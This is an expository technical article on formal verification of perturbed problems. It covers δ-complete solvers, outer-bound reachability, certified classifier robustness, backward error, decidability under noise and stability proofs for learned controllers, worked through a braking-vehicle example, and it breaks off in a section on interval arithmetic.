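# What a guarantee about a slightly perturbed problem says about the real system

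## Four kinds of proof about a nearby problem

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program, a braking controller or a neural network, behaves as its designers require. The requirement may be that a robot never hits a wall, or that an image classifier keeps its label when a few pixels change. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case of a mathematical model of the system, even when there are infinitely many. Often, though, nobody can prove the requirement for the original model. One obstacle is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula over the real numbers has a solution if the formula may contain the sine function, as Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. Another is the amount of computation a proof can require.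 When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reviewed the exact methods for neural networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes.

Researchers often answer a slightly different question (the perturbed problem) from the one first posed (the exact problem). They may loosen each constraint a little, replace the set of possible behaviours with a larger and simpler set, look only at a ball of inputs around one example, or average a classifier's answers over random noise. Most people want to know about the physical system, so the answer has to carry over to the exact problem, then to the deployed program (the code as it runs, with its number format and hardware), and then to the physical system.

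The later steps are easy to overlook. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, works through a safety proof for a bouncing ball and then imagines renaming the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx. The proof would still succeed, but it would not make any car safer. The model does not fit real balls either, because the proof assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. Platzer also notes that such proofs use real numbers of infinite precision, which no processor computes with.

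### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle moving at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² with a wall 41 m ahead. It needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m to stop, so it stops with a metre to spare. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to show that a robot avoids collisions if it keeps a distance given by the same term, v²/2b, where b is its braking power, plus terms for the obstacle's speed and the robot's own acceleration and reaction time. The example leaves out these additional terms to keep the arithmetic short, but at 20 m/s a reaction time of 0.05 s would use up the whole spare metre.

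Real brakes vary. If braking can differ from 5 m/s² by as much as 0.2, it can be as low as 4.8, and the vehicle then needs 41.7 m to stop and crashes. If braking can differ by at most 0.1, the lowest value is 4.9, so the vehicle needs at most 40.8 m and always stops in time. The threshold is about 4.88 m/s², where the stopping distance is exactly 41 m.

The margin is the distance from the present situation to that changeover, measured in the units of whatever varies. For braking it is 0.12 m/s². For speed it is 0.25 m/s, since at 20.25 m/s the vehicle would just reach the wall, and for the position of the wall it is 1 m. A proof that varies one quantity at a time does not cover cases where two vary together. A speed of 20.2 m/s and a braking of 4.9 m/s² are each within their own margin, but a vehicle with both needs 41.6 m to stop and hits the wall.

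### The four logical forms

**Some perturbation breaks it.** In the approach of Gao and colleagues, an engineer writes the danger as a formula, so that any solution is a crash, and gives it to a solver. The δ-weakening of the formula loosens every constraint by a small number δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. The solver returns "unsat" when the exact formula has no solution, or "δ-sat" when the weakened one has a solution. They prove that the weakened formula has a solution exactly when some shift of the constraints, none larger than δ, produces a formula that has one. In the braking case, looking only at the constraint a = 5, a δ-sat answer at 0.2 has the form

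there is a c with |c| ≤ 0.2 such that the vehicle crashes at 5 + c.

Here c = −0.2 works, but that implies nothing about c = 0, the vehicle as specified. An unsat answer applies to the exact formula, so an engineer who wants to cover every braking value within 0.1 of 5 has to write 4.9 ≤ a ≤ 5.1 into that formula before running the solver.

**No member of a larger set breaks it.** The reachable set contains everything the system can do from its permitted starting points. It usually has an awkward shape, so tools compute an outer bound, a simpler set that contains all of it, and check that set:

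for every s in the outer bound, s is safe.

The reachable set lies inside the computed set, so it is safe too. With braking between 4.9 and 5.1, the true stopping distances run from 39.2 to 40.8 m. A tool that computes the wider range 39 to 40.9 m still proves that the vehicle stops before the wall. If the tool computes 39 to 41.2 m, the proof fails because the top of that range lies beyond the wall, even though no permitted braking value takes the vehicle there.

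A safety condition can require much more clearance than a robot needs. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that circles at speed 4 with a reaction time of 1, on a circle so small that it never gets further than 2/π, about 0.64, from where it started. Their simpler safety condition encloses the motion in a box and requires a clearance of 4, more than six times that distance. They then proved a second condition that follows the curve.

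**No input in this ball changes the answer.** This is the usual form for classifiers. Given an input x and a classifier F, a certified radius r supports the claim

for every x′ within distance r of x, F(x′) = F(x).

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) define r* as the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different class. A valid certificate has a radius r smaller than r*. If a classifier sorts braking values into "stops" and "crashes" with a threshold of 4.88, then r* at the input 5 is 0.12, so a certified radius of 0.1 is valid.

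The claim is only that the answer stays the same within the ball. Cullen and colleagues stress that the answer may be wrong throughout it. Suppose careless training has set the classifier's threshold at 4.5. At 4.65 the classifier outputs "stops" and can have a certified radius of just under 0.15, even though every braking value in that ball leads to hitting the wall.

**The average over noise does not change.** Cohen and colleagues begin with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input. They then certify a radius R for g:

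for every x′ closer to x than R, g(x′) = g(x).

The guarantee now covers g, not the base classifier f. This does no harm when there is a single threshold. They show that for a linear classifier, g and f are identical and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. But suppose a fault makes the brakes release whenever the deceleration is between 4.95 and 4.96, and f predicts this correctly. Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an input of 4.955. About 4 draws in 100 land in the faulty band and another 22 fall below the 4.88 threshold, so "stops" gets the majority, 74 to 26. A certificate for g at that point would be correct even though the vehicle would hit the wall.

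### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property holds for the model it was given. It is complete if it proves every property that holds, given enough time. Suppose a verifier tested braking values of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and returned "proved". Its answer would be correct for the ordinary brakes, because stopping distance falls steadily as braking rises, but wrong for the brakes with the faulty band, so the verifier is unsound. The tool that computed 39 to 41.2 m may be sound, but it is incomplete because it failed to prove a property that holds.

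Most people who work on verification would give up completeness before soundness. Platzer treats soundness as the one property that a logic cannot do without. The annual competition for neural network verifiers also penalises wrong answers more than missing ones. Under the 2025 rules, a correct result earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong result lost 150 points (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each specification in the competition describes a counterexample, and "proved" means that no input fits the description. When two tools disagreed, the organisers asked the one reporting a violation for its counterexample and ran that input through the network. Anyone with the model can check a violation this way, while checking a proof takes more work.

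Some tools are both sound and complete, within limits. PyRAT was one of the 2025 entrants. Its developers say that its output bounds are always sound and that, given enough time, it is complete for networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero). Every problem in the competition had a time limit, so PyRAT could run out of time before reaching an answer.

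A false alarm is a reported violation that exists only in the perturbed problem. It can come from an outer bound that is too loose, as with the 41.2 m bound, or from a tolerance wider than the deviations that actually occur. If measurements show that the real brakes never deviate from 5 m/s² by more than 0.05, the real stopping distance never exceeds 40.4 m, and the crash at 4.8 is a false alarm. Gao and colleagues defend δ-sat answers by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a small perturbation makes it unsafe. That is a good argument when the physical system could undergo the perturbation. The report would be a useful warning on a wet road where braking does fall to 4.8, but if the brakes stay within 0.05 of 5 m/s², it is a reason to rerun the analysis with a smaller tolerance.

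### The tolerance and the margin

The analysis at 0.1 settles the matter for those brakes, and the reason is general. Let d be the largest deviation that really occurs, τ the tolerance that the proof covers, and m the true margin. If the property holds for every perturbation up to τ, and d ≤ τ, then each real value is one of the values covered, so the property holds for it. And if τ reaches m, the permitted range includes a value at which the property fails, so no sound verifier can produce the proof. A useful proof therefore needs

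d ≤ τ < m.

For the vehicle, this is 0.05 ≤ τ < 0.12. A proof at τ = 0.02 would be correct but would not cover the brakes, and no proof exists at τ = 0.2. If d were 0.15, no tolerance would work, and the engineer would need better brakes or a lower speed. Finding a genuine crash within 0.2 and a proof at 0.1 would place the margin between those numbers. If a verifier stops without finding a proof or a crash, the range does not narrow, because an incomplete verifier may fail at tolerances well below m.

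Other branches of verification use the same rule. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, apply it to whole signals, such as a voltage over time. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals meet this requirement, but one meets it so narrowly that a little bounded noise makes it fail. They call the distance from a signal to the nearest violating signal its robustness degree. If every signal of the system stays within δ of a nominal signal whose robustness degree exceeds δ, they all meet the requirement. *EvTL: A Temporal Logic for the Transient Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) derives a counterpart for two systems, in which a property carries over from one to the other when the first system's robustness is greater than the distance between them.

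A yes-or-no answer leaves out the number that this comparison needs. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) gives the example of gates at a railway crossing. Two models both violate the specification, but the gates close 58 seconds before the train arrives in one and only one second before in the other.

The other number, d, has to come from outside the proof. Mitsch and colleagues take their bounds on sensors and actuators from specifications or experiments, and note that if a bound is probabilistic, the guarantee becomes a probability of safety. The deviation and the tolerance must also be for the same quantity. For example, knowing the braking deceleration to within 0.05 m/s² does not help if the proof covers only changes in the wall's position.

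### Backward error and the condition number

Numerical analysts have an older version of the same idea. A computer rounds as it calculates, so its answers are seldom exact. The obvious measure of the error is the distance between the computed answer and the true one, called the forward error. In the 1950s and 1960s, James Wilkinson popularised a different measure, the backward error, which is how far the data would have to move to make the computed answer exactly right. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, defines it as the smallest change Δx for which the computed answer y equals f(x + Δx). *A random walk through experimental mathematics* (2018) gives the example of 17/12, which approximates the square root of 2 and is exactly the square root of 2 + 1/144.

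Suppose that, because of rounding, a program prints 40.4 m for the vehicle's stopping distance. That is the exact answer for a braking deceleration of 4.95 m/s², so the backward error is 0.05 m/s². If the deceleration is not known more precisely than that, the printed answer is as good as can be expected. But this result covers only one nearby value, so it does not show that the vehicle stops for all nearby values. For some computations, the output is not exact for any nearby data.

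To get back to the error in the answer, one needs the condition number, which measures how strongly a problem magnifies relative changes in its data. For a function of one variable, *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), also by Higham, gives it as |x f′(x)/f(x)|, and for small errors

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error,

with both errors relative. For v²/2a the condition number is 1 with respect to braking and 2 with respect to speed. A backward error of 1% in braking therefore means an error of about 1% in the distance, which is the 0.4 m in the printout. The split is useful because it separates two causes of a bad answer. A large forward error may come from a careless program or, as *Synthesizing Backward Error Bounds, Backward* (2026) explains, from a problem that is hard to solve accurately however good the program. *Bean: A Language for Backward Error Analysis* (2025)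 presents a programming language that derives sound bounds on the backward error automatically, which deals with the program's share.

The stopping distance is an easy problem in this sense, but the clearance in front of the wall is a hard one. The clearance is 41 − v²/2a, or 1 m, and its condition number with respect to braking is 40, because any change in the 40 m stopping distance is measured against a clearance of only 1 m. The same 1% change in braking now reduces the clearance by about 40%, from 1 m to 0.6 m. At the changeover, near 4.88 m/s², the clearance is zero and the condition number is infinite. Higham notes that for matrix inverses, eigenvalues and polynomial roots, the condition number is the reciprocal of the relative distance to the nearest problem where it becomes infinite. The clearance closely follows this pattern, which predicts a margin of 1/40 of 5 m/s², or 0.125 m/s²,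 against a true margin of 0.122 m/s².

An engineer can thus estimate the margin and pick a tolerance worth trying before attempting a proof. The estimate cannot replace the proof, because it treats the curve as a straight line and because software usually only estimates the condition number. The Netlib guide to LAPACK, a standard linear algebra library, warns that estimating the condition number can, in very rare cases, lead to error bounds that are too small.

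## Reading a "satisfiable up to δ" answer and choosing δ

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a formula made of numerical constraints joined by "and" and "or", and looks for values that satisfy it. When the constraints use only addition and multiplication, an algorithm that Alfred Tarski published in 1948 settles every case, though it can take an impractically long time. Sine removes that guarantee, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. In slides about their solver dReal, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) give this example:

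sin²(πx) + sin²(πy) + sin²(πz) = 0 and x³ + y³ = z³.

The first constraint forces x, y and z to be whole numbers, so the formula is a question about sums of cubes. A solver that handled every formula of this kind could decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that. Exact solving remains impossible in general even when the variables are confined to bounded intervals. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, point out that an exact solver for bounded intervals could compute fixed points that no algorithm can compute.

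### The two permitted answers

Gao and colleagues changed the question to one that an algorithm can always answer. They first rewrite each constraint as an equation f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that can take any value from zero up to some bound. The δ-weakening then allows |f(x)| ≤ δ in place of f(x) = 0, so g(x) ≥ 0 loosens to g(x) ≥ −δ. Every variable has to stay within a bounded interval, and the weakening leaves those intervals alone. The solver must return an answer that this table permits:

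| Exact formula | Weakened formula | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| has a solution | has a solution | δ-sat |
| has none | has a solution | δ-sat or unsat |
| has none | has none | unsat |

There is no fourth row, because an exact solution also satisfies the looser constraints. In the middle row both answers are correct, and the solver may give either.

Suppose two parts of a machine pass each other, and the gap between them in metres after t seconds is (t − 1)² + 0.0005, for t between 0 and 2. The gap is smallest at t = 1, where it is half a millimetre, so the parts never touch. An engineer checks this by asking the solver for a time when the gap is zero or less. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula is true whenever the gap is at most 0.001 m, which is the case for t from about 0.978 to 1.022. The solver may therefore answer δ-sat although there is no collision. If δ is below the smallest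 gap of 0.0005, for example 0.0001, the weakened formula has no solution and the solver must answer unsat.

### How a solver arrives at its answer

Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always find a permitted answer, and their proof describes such an algorithm. For a single constraint f(x) = 0, the algorithm covers the range of x with a finite grid, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. It computes f to within δ/8 at each grid point and checks whether the absolute value of the result is below δ/2. If a grid point passes, |f| is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 there, so the weakened formula has a solution and the algorithm returns δ-sat. If no grid point passes, |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every one of them. Since f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point, |f| is above δ/8 everywhere, so the exact formula has no solution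 and the algorithm returns unsat.

Both answers are possible for the machine parts. Their gap changes by at most 2 m per second, so for δ = 0.001 a spacing of 0.000125 s is fine enough, which gives about 16,000 grid points. The threshold δ/2 is 0.0005, exactly the gap at t = 1. The computed value there can be anywhere between 0.000375 and 0.000625, so whether the procedure returns δ-sat or unsat depends on the rounding error. For δ = 0.0001 the threshold is 0.00005, and no permitted rounding error can bring the computed gap that low, so the answer is unsat.

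The grid works for any function that a computer can approximate as closely as required, including exponentials, sine and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. It is impractical because two variables at the same spacing would need about 256 million points. Even so, the perturbed problem is much easier than the exact one. Gao and colleagues show that it is NP-complete for formulas with addition, multiplication, exponentials and sine, the same difficulty class as finding a true-or-false assignment that satisfies a logical formula. Differential equations can make it PSPACE-complete.

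Practical solvers such as dReal use branch-and-prune. The solver starts with a box that contains all permitted values of the variables and prunes the parts that cannot contain a solution. For x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can cut the range of y to between 0 and 2, because any larger y makes y² greater than x. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver splits the box in two and continues with each half. It returns δ-sat if it reaches a remaining box so small that the functions change by less than δ across it, or unsat if no boxes are left.

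Gao and colleagues prove that this algorithm is δ-complete, meaning that it always stops with a permitted answer, exactly when the pruning step meets three conditions:

- Pruning never enlarges a box. Otherwise the algorithm may run forever.
- A box that survives must still look as if it could contain a solution, in the sense that the computed bounds on each function include zero. A routine without this condition could cut the range −1 to 1 down to the single point 1 for the equation x² + 1 = 0, and the solver would answer δ-sat at a point where the left side is 2.
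- Pruning never discards a true solution. A routine that discarded every box would make the solver answer unsat to everything.

The last condition is what makes an unsat answer trustworthy.

When both unsat and δ-sat are permitted, the solver's answer can depend on how the formula is written. Solvers use interval arithmetic to bound a function over a whole box, and the computed range can be wider than the true one. For (t − 1)² + 0.0005 with t from 0 to 2, the computed range is 0.0005 to 1.0005, which excludes zero, so the solver discards the box at once and answers unsat whatever δ is. If a program multiplies out the brackets to get t² − 2t + 1.0005, interval arithmetic treats t² and 2t as if they varied independently and gives −2.9995 to 5.0005. With δ = 0.001, a basic solver halves its boxes until they are narrower than 0.0005 s. After twelve halvings, the box from 1 to 1.00049 is small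 enough and its range still includes zero, so the solver answers δ-sat. With δ = 0.0001, the solver continues, and after the thirteenth halving every box has a range entirely above zero, so it answers unsat.

### δ has units

If the engineer writes the gap in millimetres, the constraint becomes 1000(t − 1)² + 0.5 ≤ 0. With δ = 0.001 the solver must now answer unsat, because the smallest gap is 0.5 and the weakened constraint accepts only gaps up to 0.001. The same δ now stands for a thousandth of a millimetre instead of a whole one. In kilometres, even δ = 0.0001 would permit δ-sat, since it would stand for 10 cm. Multiplying a constraint by a positive constant leaves its exact solutions unchanged but changes the solutions of the weakened constraint, so a report that a solver "ran with δ = 0.001" can't be interpreted without the units and scaling of each constraint.

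A formula usually mixes quantities with different units. Setting δ = 0.001 then loosens a distance constraint by 0.001 m, a speed constraint by 0.001 m/s and an angle constraint by 0.001 radians, whether or not these errors are comparable. A simple remedy is to divide each constraint by a suitable tolerance and set δ = 1, which loosens each constraint by its own tolerance. If positions are uncertain by 0.01 m and speeds by 0.1 m/s, the engineer divides the position constraints by 0.01 and the speed constraints by 0.1.

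### Getting a margin, or a definite violation

An unsat answer covers only the exact formula, so getting one at δ = 0.001 does not prove a margin of 0.001. The solver may return unsat for the machine parts at that setting even though their gap at t = 1 is only 0.0005 m.

To obtain a margin, the engineer loosens the formula by hand and uses the solver to try to refute the loosened version. For the machine parts, the engineer checks whether the gap is ever 0.0004 m or less, with δ set to 0.00005. The solver's own weakening raises the limit to 0.00045 m, but the gap is always larger than that, so the solver must return unsat. This proves that the gap always exceeds 0.0004 m. The amount loosened by hand is the tolerance τ in the earlier rule, and the solver must confirm that tolerance whenever τ + δ is less than the true margin m. A second query at 0.0006 m must return δ-sat, which shows that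 the gap is at most 0.00065 m at some moment. Together, the two answers place the smallest gap between 0.0004 and 0.00065 m.

The opposite adjustment can turn a δ-sat answer into proof of a real violation. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, needed this for formulas of the form "there is an x such that for all y". Their algorithm looks for counterexamples y and uses them to rule out values of x. A spurious counterexample rules out nothing, so the algorithm could report an arbitrary small box as its solution. To prevent this, they tighten the counterexample query by ε and solve it with a tolerance δ′ smaller than ε. Any point the solver returns then violates the original condition by at least ε − δ′.

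Suppose the machine parts do collide, because the gap is (t − 1)² − 0.0005. The engineer asks for a time at which the gap is −0.0002 m or less, with δ′ = 0.0001. The solver must answer δ-sat and return a time at which the gap is at most −0.0001 m, which is a real collision. This query can miss shallow collisions, because an unsat answer would show only that the parts never overlap by 0.0002 m or more.

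This does not work for equations, since no number has an absolute value of −0.0002 or less. For an equation in one variable, a change of sign can prove that a solution exists instead, because a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere between them.

Another way to get a firm answer is to ask about the safe outcome as well. The method in *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) asks the solver two questions about each box of parameter values: whether some value makes the system unsafe, and whether some value keeps it safe. For the vehicle that brakes in front of a wall, unsat to the first question for the box 4.9 to 5.1 m/s² means that the vehicle stops in time at every value in the box. Unsat to the second question for the box 4.5 to 4.8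 means that it crashes at every value. For the box 4.8 to 4.9, both answers are δ-sat, so the solver has to split the box further. A narrow undecided strip always remains around 4.88, where the outcome changes.

### Does unsafe under a small perturbation mean unsafe?

One argument is that a system is hardly safe if a small perturbation makes it unsafe. The dReal slides by Gao, Kong and Clarke put this more bluntly: "You shouldn't rely on it anyway." The argument holds only if every loosened constraint describes something that can really vary by δ, and many do not.

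Some constraints only connect one part of the model to another. To check a system over n steps, engineers write an equation linking each state to the next, and the δ-weakening loosens all n equations. Suppose a model uses 1,000 steps to describe a braking vehicle that stops 1 m short of a wall. With δ = 0.001 m, a solution of the weakened formula can move the vehicle forward an extra millimetre at every step, so that it touches the wall after 1,000 steps. Real vehicles can brake less hard than expected, but that is a different perturbation from jumping forward between steps, which they do not do.

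Variables that represent switches cause similar trouble. If a variable is 0 when a valve is closed and 1 when it is open, a δ of 0.5 allows the value 0.5, which counts as both closed and open. Gao and colleagues require δ to be below 0.5 in a proof that encodes true and false as numbers.

A weakened formula can also leave out perturbations that occur in the real system. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) uses δ to bound a disturbance of the dynamics, so the system's rate of change can differ from the model's by up to δ at every instant. These errors can build up over time. A speed error of 0.1 m/s that lasts ten seconds puts a vehicle 1 m from its predicted position, and a proof that allows only for a 0.1 m error in the final position does not cover this.

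Inspecting the values the solver returns is therefore the most useful response to a δ-sat answer. Substituting them into the exact constraints shows which constraints they break and by how much. If each broken constraint describes a physical quantity that can deviate that far, the engineer has found a weakness in the design. If the values break only a linking equation or a switch, the next step is to reduce δ or improve the formula.

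Gao and colleagues do not extend their argument to theorem proving, because a mathematical statement, unlike a physical system, does not have to be robust to small errors in construction. They suggest negating the statement and running the solver on the negation. An unsat answer proves the statement. After a δ-sat answer, one tries again with a smaller δ, but this may never end. For example, sin x ≤ x holds for every x from 0 to 1, with equality at x = 0. Its negation, sin x > x, has no solution in that range, but x = 0 satisfies the weakened negation however small δ is, so the solver may answer δ-sat every time.

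### When perturbation makes verification decidable

Refinement ends for statements that hold with some room to spare. Researchers had already found similar results for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, as a room with a thermostat does. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it reaches an unsafe state. To prove this, researchers construct a hybrid system that imitates a computer and stores the computer's memory in the exact value of a real number. Many researchers suspected that the noise in any physical system would ruin such a construction.

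In *Analysis of hybrid systems*, Fränzle (1999) proved the suspicion for systems with linear or polynomial dynamics. The paper's method can fail only when safety depends on a complete absence of noise. Fränzle also showed that safety becomes fully decidable if one ignores low-probability effects of noise.

Two years later, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, explained where the decidability comes from. They let noise smaller than ε disturb the system throughout its run, and counted a state as reachable under noise only if the system could reach it for every ε > 0. Simulating the system gives a one-sided test for ordinary reachability. If the system reaches the target, the simulation eventually shows this, but if it never does, the simulation never ends.

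Reachability under noise has a one-sided test in the other direction. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) gives an explicit version for systems that move in discrete steps. It divides the state space into small cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the system could move from the first to the second in one step. If a single step stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the cells are smaller than ε/(2L + 2), every path along the arrows matches a trajectory with noise below ε. So if noise of size ε cannot carry the system to the target, a fine enough grid contains no path to it, and a finite search can confirm this.

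A system is robust in this sense if arbitrarily small noise adds no states to those it can reach. Both tests then concern the same set of states, so if they run side by side, one of them must finish. Asarin and Bouajjani prove this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and for three kinds of continuous or hybrid system. They also show that, for systems in general, reachability under noise is as undecidable as ordinary reachability, except that now only a "no" answer is guaranteed eventually.

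*Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Raskin, 2000) is compatible with Asarin and Bouajjani's result, though it appears to conclude the opposite. It counts a behaviour only if it belongs to a whole tube of behaviours with slightly different timing. Henzinger and Raskin prove that reachability stays undecidable for rectangular automata, a simple class of hybrid system, by encoding a computation in a tube of positive width instead of a single trajectory. They remove isolated behaviours and want an algorithm for every automaton in the class, whereas Asarin and Bouajjani add noisy behaviours and have an algorithm only for systems where the additions make no difference. A reader who sees a problem called "decidable under perturbation" therefore needs to check which kind of perturbation the theorem uses and whether it covers all systems or only robust ones.

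Ratschan's later paper, *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable*, extends the positive result with an algorithm for a very general class of hybrid systems in continuous time. The algorithm stops on every robust problem but may run forever on others. Ratschan argues that this covers the cases that occur in practice, because well-designed systems are usually robust. That expectation is reasonable, but an engineer learns that a particular design is robust only when the algorithm stops, and the theorem does not limit how long that takes.

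Franek and colleagues prove a similar theorem for formulas. They call a formula robust if its truth value stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the functions in it. The claim that sin x = 0 for some x between −1 and 1 is robustly true, since the curve crosses zero and a slight shift only moves the crossing. That sin x = 1 for some x between 1 and 2 is true but not robust, because the curve only touches 1 and lowering it slightly leaves no solution. Their procedure uses the topological degree, which extends the change-of-sign test to several equations.

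A δ-complete solver always stops, but a δ-sat answer may concern only the weakened formula. Any answer from the procedure of Franek and colleagues applies to the exact formula, but the procedure may not stop. It also requires basic formulas to have at least as many equations as unknowns, or no equations at all. They prove that some restriction of this kind is necessary for any such procedure that can learn about the functions only by computing bounds on them. They do not claim that the procedure is efficient.

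Robustness also depends on how one writes the formula. Franek and colleagues note that "x − 1 = 0 for some x between 0 and 2" is robust, but the formula that states the same equation twice, joined by "and", is not. A perturbation can shift the two copies by different amounts, and then no x satisfies both.

Loops raise a further difficulty in defining robust safety. To prove a loop safe, one finds an invariant, a set that each pass through the loop starts in and never leaves. An obvious definition of robust safety requires the system to stay strictly inside the safe set even when it starts on the edge of the initial set, which is impossible at time zero when the invariant serves as both sets. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) changes the definition at time zero and shows that differential dynamic logic, the logic behind Platzer's bouncing-ball proof, can then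 prove a loop safe whenever somebody supplies a robust invariant.

### Stability proofs for learned controllers

A controller that holds a drone in place should return it to its resting point (the equilibrium) after a gust of wind. Engineers often prove this with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the drone can take. Either the controller or V may be a trained neural network. Training doesn't guarantee that these conditions hold everywhere, so a solver has to check them.

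The conditions have no margin at the equilibrium. For example, suppose a system has x′ = −x and V = x². Along any motion, V changes at the rate −2x², which is zero at x = 0 and negative everywhere else. The solver looks for a counterexample, an x other than 0 with −2x² ≥ 0, and none exists. But the weakened constraint is −2x² ≥ −δ, and every x within √(δ/2) of zero satisfies it. That distance is about 0.022 for δ = 0.001 and 0.0007 for δ = 0.000001. Reducing δ moves the δ-sat answers closer to the equilibrium but never eliminates them.

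The engineer cannot ignore these answers when the controller is learned. Suppose that training leaves the resting point slightly off target, so that x′ = −(x − 0.01). V now really rises when x is between 0 and 0.01, at a rate of up to 0.00005. At δ = 0.001, the solver can return δ-sat with the same point near zero for both controllers, so the engineer cannot tell from the answer alone which one has the fault.

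Numerically robust proof rules avoid the problem by proving a slightly weaker property. The system no longer has to settle exactly at the equilibrium, only to stay within a small distance ε of it. The rule uses a second, smaller distance ε′ and has three conditions:

- At distance ε or more from the equilibrium, V is at least α.
- Within distance ε′, V is at most β, where β is less than α.
- At distance ε′ or more, V falls at a rate of at least γ, where γ is greater than zero.

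A system that starts within ε′ never reaches ε. To do so, it would have to move from a state where V is at most β to one where V is at least α, but V decreases all the way from ε′ to ε.

The off-target controller passes this test. With V = x², ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, we can choose α = 0.009, β = 0.003 and γ = 0.002. Each condition then holds with at least 0.0005 to spare, so a solver with δ below 0.0005 must confirm all three. This proves that a system starting within 0.05 of the target stays within 0.1 of it, but not that it comes to rest on the target, and this system rests 0.01 away.

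Safety proofs have the same weakness at a boundary. A barrier function B is negative where the system starts and positive where it is unsafe, and the proof requires B to be falling wherever the system reaches B = 0. Loosening that equation adds points on either side of the boundary, where B may be rising. In the robust version, the system starts where B ≤ −ε, and B must fall at a rate of at least γ wherever B = −ε. The system therefore cannot cross B = −ε and stays away from B = 0, so small numerical errors don't invalidate the proof.

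A more permissive version lets the system cross the inner line for a while, as long as B stays below a fixed negative value and the system is back strictly inside the line after a set time. This version suits barriers that some motions briefly cross, but it takes longer because the solver has to compute those motions. In both versions, ε allows for the solver's numerical errors. The robust barrier functions in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* allow for physical disturbances instead, and a real controller may need to allow for both.

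The conditions themselves can be exact for ReLU networks, a common type. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces and has no derivative where they meet. Earlier methods mostly handled this by bounding every value the derivative might take. They sometimes rejected valid barriers, and none could prove that a barrier was wrong. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the system cannot leave the set that the network marks as safe. The condition is that, in each linear piece the set's boundary runs through, the motion on the boundary must not point outwards. The paper's algorithm finds one such piece, follows the boundary through neighbouring pieces until it has covered them all, and checks each with an SMT solver or an optimiser. A failed check is now evidence against the barrier itself.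 But if the dynamics include a sine, the SMT solver may have to be δ-complete, and a δ-sat answer is then still ambiguous wherever the motion runs exactly along the boundary.

Exact checking also becomes slow as networks grow. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, describe SMT solving as a bottleneck for control barrier functions, which certify that some permitted control action can always keep the system safe. They replace the exact condition with linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics. If the bounds satisfy the condition, so does the network; otherwise, the algorithm divides the region into smaller parts and computes tighter bounds. The method handles larger networks than SMT-based checking, but when it fails, the engineer does not know whether the barrier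 is wrong or the bounds are too loose.

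## Bounding everything a system could do and sorting out false alarms

Set propagation follows a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows only one. It computes an outer bound on the results of the first operation, uses that bound as the input to the second, and continues through to the output, so the final bound contains everything the model can produce. As with the stopping distances, the model is proven safe if the final bound lies entirely outside the unsafe set, but if the two partly overlap, the model could be safe or unsafe.

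This reasoning requires a bound that contains everything the system could do. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT* that some researchers replace a system's equations with a model fitted to data. Such a model can be too high in some places and too low in others, so a proof about the model does not carry over to the original equations.

### Intervals and small margins

The simplest sets are intervals. To multiply two intervals, a tool multiplies their end points in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, both x and 1 − x range from 0 to 1, so the computed interval for x(1 − x) is [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25]. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic includes the impossible case where both factors are 1.

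Suppose that values above 0.3 are unsafe. The bound of 1 then raises a false alarm. The usual remedy is to split the input range into equal pieces and bound each piece separately:

| Pieces | Highest bound on any piece |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
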